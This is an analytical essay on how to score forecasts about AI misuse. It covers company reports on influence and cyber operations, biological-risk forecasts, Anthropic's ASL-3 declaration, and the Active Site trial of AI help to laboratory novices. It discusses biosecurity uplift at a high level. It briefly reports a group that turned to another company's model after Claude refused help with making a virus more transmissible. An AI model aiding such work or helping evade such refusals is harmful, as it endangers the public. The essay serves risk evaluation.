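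Companies gain from appearing both capable and vigilant. Forecasts of serious AI attacks score better if a company exaggerates what attackers achieved with its model, and worse if it exaggerates how early it stopped them or leaves out cases it caught late. In *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google promoted its security products alongside its November warning. OpenAI's low ratings for influence operations may be accurate, but they also suit a company that wants to show its models do little harm. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned against relying too heavily on OpenAI's 2024 findings, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*.

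Commercial interests can also affect what a company chooses to report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts, probably Chinese, that had tried to influence debates about OpenAI's own industry. Even if every fact is right, readers may wonder why the company chose that subject. By the same reasoning, admissions that embarrass a company deserve extra weight, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its model had helped spies break into real organisations.

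### Making the reports checkable

Companies could start by putting every case into the same categories each year. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave a Russian campaign a low 3 on the Breakout Scale. This is higher than the rating of any of the five operations from 2024, and readers can compare them because OpenAI used the same scale. But one campaign can't show a trend, so OpenAI would need to publish ratings for all the campaigns it finds.

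AI companies should also publish totals for the misuse they find. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, 67.3 per cent, or about 560, had used AI to make hacking tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic could repeat the count every year, as long as it disclosed any changes in how it finds offenders.

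With fixed categories and totals, a company could make forecasts that outsiders could score. Anthropic might write, with its own choice of numbers:

There is a 70 per cent probability that at least 20 per cent of the accounts Anthropic bans for cyber misuse in 2027 will have used AI to run several stages of an attack without human approval between them. Outside reviewers will estimate the share by 1 July 2028 from a random sample of 200 of these accounts.

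Technical indicators and names let outsiders investigate. OpenAI named the fake think tank at the centre of the August campaign, the International Burke Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations then found that the institute's website listed at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The Iranian articles from the October report will be harder to check because OpenAI did not name the outlets that ran them. If publishing an indicator would tip off an attacker, a company can wait a few months before publishing it.

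Outside reviewers also need access to cases the company did not choose to publish. Two of them could separately classify 100 random banned accounts, with names removed and without seeing the company's own labels. If they found that ten had been used for nearly autonomous attacks, the share among all banned accounts would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent. They should also examine a sample of accounts that the company's software flagged but its staff did not ban, since a count of banned accounts leaves out any attackers the company didn't ban.

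## Biological misuse, where the feared event has not happened

No one is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of AI. An evaluator can count ransomware attacks or fake videos, but for biological attacks there are only forecasts, and the probabilities are so low that decades could pass without anyone learning which forecasts were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 study of the risks from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain levels of skill first.

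A government might plan quite differently for a risk five times as high. But if r is the yearly risk, the chance of n years without an epidemic is (1 − r)ⁿ, and for a long time the two risks give similar answers:

| Years | No epidemic at 0.3% a year | No epidemic at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 92.7% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 68.5% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 22.1% |

A reader who thinks the two rates equally likely and then sees five years without an epidemic should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 51.5 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 240 years without an epidemic, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout, which nobody expects of AI. A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher rate by five to one.

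Scores don't help much either. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the forecast of 0.3 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and the forecast of 1.5 per cent gets 0.000225. Both are almost perfect, but a forecast of zero would beat them. The logarithmic score would also rank the forecast of zero first if there were no epidemic. If there were one, the forecast of zero would get an infinite penalty, compared with 5.8 and 4.2 for the other two.

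The historical record is also weak evidence. Hummel (2026) notes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that in the years after September 2001 terrorists only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, although the American government feared much worse. That is a good reason to distrust the most alarming forecasts of the time. But even if the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack had been 11 per cent, there would have been a one in twenty chance of 25 years without one.

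Adjudicators might also disagree about whether the event had happened. People still dispute whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, and if "human-caused" includes accidents, the base rate is one epidemic in the past 25 years, or 4 per cent a year. If it didn't, the base rate may be zero. This one dispute could therefore change the base rate by 4 percentage points, which is more than the difference between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent.

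### "Could not rule out"

AI companies have made well-known statements about biological risk without giving probabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that includes filters to block help with biological weapons and stronger protection against model theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) said the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold. A model crosses it if it can give people who have only a basic scientific or technical education significant help to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

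That July, OpenAI similarly decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as "High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain", a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT agent*, the document that accompanied the release, that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Boaz Barak of OpenAI said the company "can't say for sure" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI used almost the same words about its next big model in *GPT-5*.

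These declarations are decisions to take a precaution, which can be justified even when the danger is improbable. They are not forecasts, and nobody can score them, just as nobody can score an official warning that something "could" happen. A company that can't rule something out might put the probability that it is true at 1 per cent or at 60 per cent. Other remarks by company staff can't be scored either. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on whether someone could use such a model to make a virus like Covid or a dangerous flu: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

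However, the thresholds concern what a model can do, and people can test that without waiting for an attack. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model was below the threshold. In May 2025, it could have turned this into a forecast by publishing its probability that it would decide within a year that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The company would still have been judging its own model, so an outside experiment would be better evidence.

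Reports of misuse are less useful for this purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that one group, tied to a military research institute, wanted help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible or harmful. When Claude refused, the group tried another company's model. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases what connection, if any, the research had with a state weapons programme. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

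Even if Weber is right, these people were trained scientists, and both companies had set their thresholds for people with little or no training. The cases also show only that the scientists asked for help, not how much more they achieved with it than they would have without it.

### When AI would match the virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its participants when AI would reach various levels of skill, and one of those forecasts can already be checked. It concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected that AI would not beat the best of five teams of expert virologists on the test until after 2030.

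The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test existing models. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a team of top virologists by April 2025, months after the survey. According to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialties. Most survey participants had been wrong by more than five years. A participant who had given this a 10 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2025 would receive a Brier penalty of 0.81.

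This result also met one of the conditions under which the median expert had put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5 per cent. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 should have risen fivefold, from 0.3 per cent. But later in 2025 the institute surveyed another panel, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The second survey defined the event slightly more broadly, also counting an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage.

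The two panels may have held different views. Or the first panel, when imagining AI that matched virologists, may have assumed it would also be much more useful in the laboratory. A model that passed the test without that added usefulness would then give them less reason to worry. Either way, a model passing the test does not mean that 1.5 per cent is the experts' current forecast.

### The Active Site trial

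The non-profit Active Site tested directly whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

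The participants had five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a virus that laboratories use to deliver genes. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety filters were off. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

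Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced the rate or more than doubled it.

So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times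 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, and GPT-5 became available to participants partway through. The results are therefore directly relevant to the companies' declarations, but they don't refute them. Because the interval reaches 2.62, Anthropic could still say that it couldn't rule out significant assistance. Its threshold also covers obtaining a weapon, which the trial didn't fully test because Active Site supplied all the materials. A larger trial could have narrowed the interval enough to show whether those models gave significant assistance.

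### Scoring the forecasts of the trial

Before the results were known, the institute asked its second panel to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts. Here they are alongside the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial:

| Forecast | Internet only | With AI | With AI ÷ internet only |
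|---|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

Every group of forecasters overestimated both the beginners and the AI. The panel's forecast of 12 per cent for the internet group was reasonable, since a true success rate of 12 per cent could quite easily have produced five successes out of 76. Its forecast of 27 per cent for the AI group is much harder to defend.

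The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, which fits their record in earlier tournaments. But the virologists came closest on the ratio between the two, which is a better measure of uplift. They greatly overestimated how well beginners would do with or without AI, but expected AI to add relatively little. Which group best predicted the effect of AI therefore depends on the measure, which ideally would have been chosen before the trial.

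The groups were also small, particularly the 17 virologists, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between groups was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, more than three quarters of the samples had the superforecasters lowest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. So the ranking is probably real, but it comes from one trial, and a forecaster who overestimated beginners on one task would probably do so on the others too.

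A Brier score needs an event that either happens or doesn't, whereas these forecasts are of a quantity. One way to score them is to ask each forecaster for several quantiles. A quantile q is a value that the forecaster thinks the result has a probability k of falling below. If the result is x, a standard penalty is:

(1 − k)(q − x) if x is below q

k(x − q) if x is equal to q or above it

Suppose one forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance that fewer than 30 per cent of the AI group will finish, and another gives the same chance that fewer than 12 per cent will. The result was 5.2 per cent, so the first gets a penalty of 6.2 and the second 1.7. Both were right, but the second gets a smaller penalty because the 12 per cent limit was closer to the result. Parry and colleagues used a score of this general kind on 12 questions to find the panel's 15 most accurate members. Their median estimate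 of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole panel. Their accuracy is a mild reason to prefer the lower figure, though people who are good at predicting students' laboratory work may not be good at predicting epidemics.

Forecasters expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did, but overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory, so raising or lowering all the forecasts would not have corrected both errors. The same model, o3, had matched the virologists on the test and was available to the beginners in the trial.

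### What has changed since 2025

The models used in the trial are now well over a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the trial with a newer study in which beginners did biological tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This result fits the idea that AI helps more with analysis than with handling cells, but the study does not replace another laboratory trial.

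*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the original trial, suggests that this division is too simple. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right fragments on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part may have been 41 per cent rather than 21.

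The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been more skilled at the physical work. The possible increase is still a good reason not to apply the trial's result to newer models.

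The panel has already made forecasts that could test this. After the panel saw the results, its median forecast was that 7 per cent of an AI group would finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. A trial of the same size could show that both figures were far too low, but distinguishing between them would take about 800 people in each group. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a trial every six months, and the organisers could combine the results of several if they kept the tasks the same.

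### From the laboratory to an attack

Even a large and successful trial would test only part of what an attacker has to do. The chance of an attack depends roughly on three things:

Expected attacks = people who try × share who can do the laboratory work × share who complete everything else

The Active Site trial provides only partial evidence about the second of these. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory, did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and made a harmless virus. Nobody had to acquire materials without arousing suspicion, work with something dangerous or cause an outbreak. AI might also affect the first number, if people decide to try an attack they would once have thought was beyond them.

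The panel's answers suggest that they saw laboratory skill as one influence among several. If half the AI group in a future trial finished the core tasks, instead of 5 per cent, the median forecast of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. A tenfold increase in success would therefore raise the risk only about fourfold, which makes sense if much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents or from people who don't need AI. Learning the actual results changed the forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

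People also disagree about whether beginners are the right group to study. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that experts matter more, because AI will make them dangerous first. If so, trials with students could keep producing reassuring results while the threat from experts grows. Most experts would complete the core tasks without AI, so a test of this claim would have to measure how much time AI saves them, or whether it lets them do things outside their own field.

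Some of the remaining steps can be tested safely. In the July 2025 study, the median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With better protection of AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. A government could ask forecasters what share of suspicious orders DNA suppliers would refuse, then authorise testers to place such orders. If the forecasters expected 90 per cent and the suppliers refused 40 per cent, the estimate of 0.4 per cent would look too low.

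Nobody can ethically test the last steps of an attack, such as releasing a pathogen. Forecasters should therefore state their probabilities for those steps separately, so that readers can see how much of a figure such as 0.3 per cent rests on laboratory evidence and how much on judgement alone.
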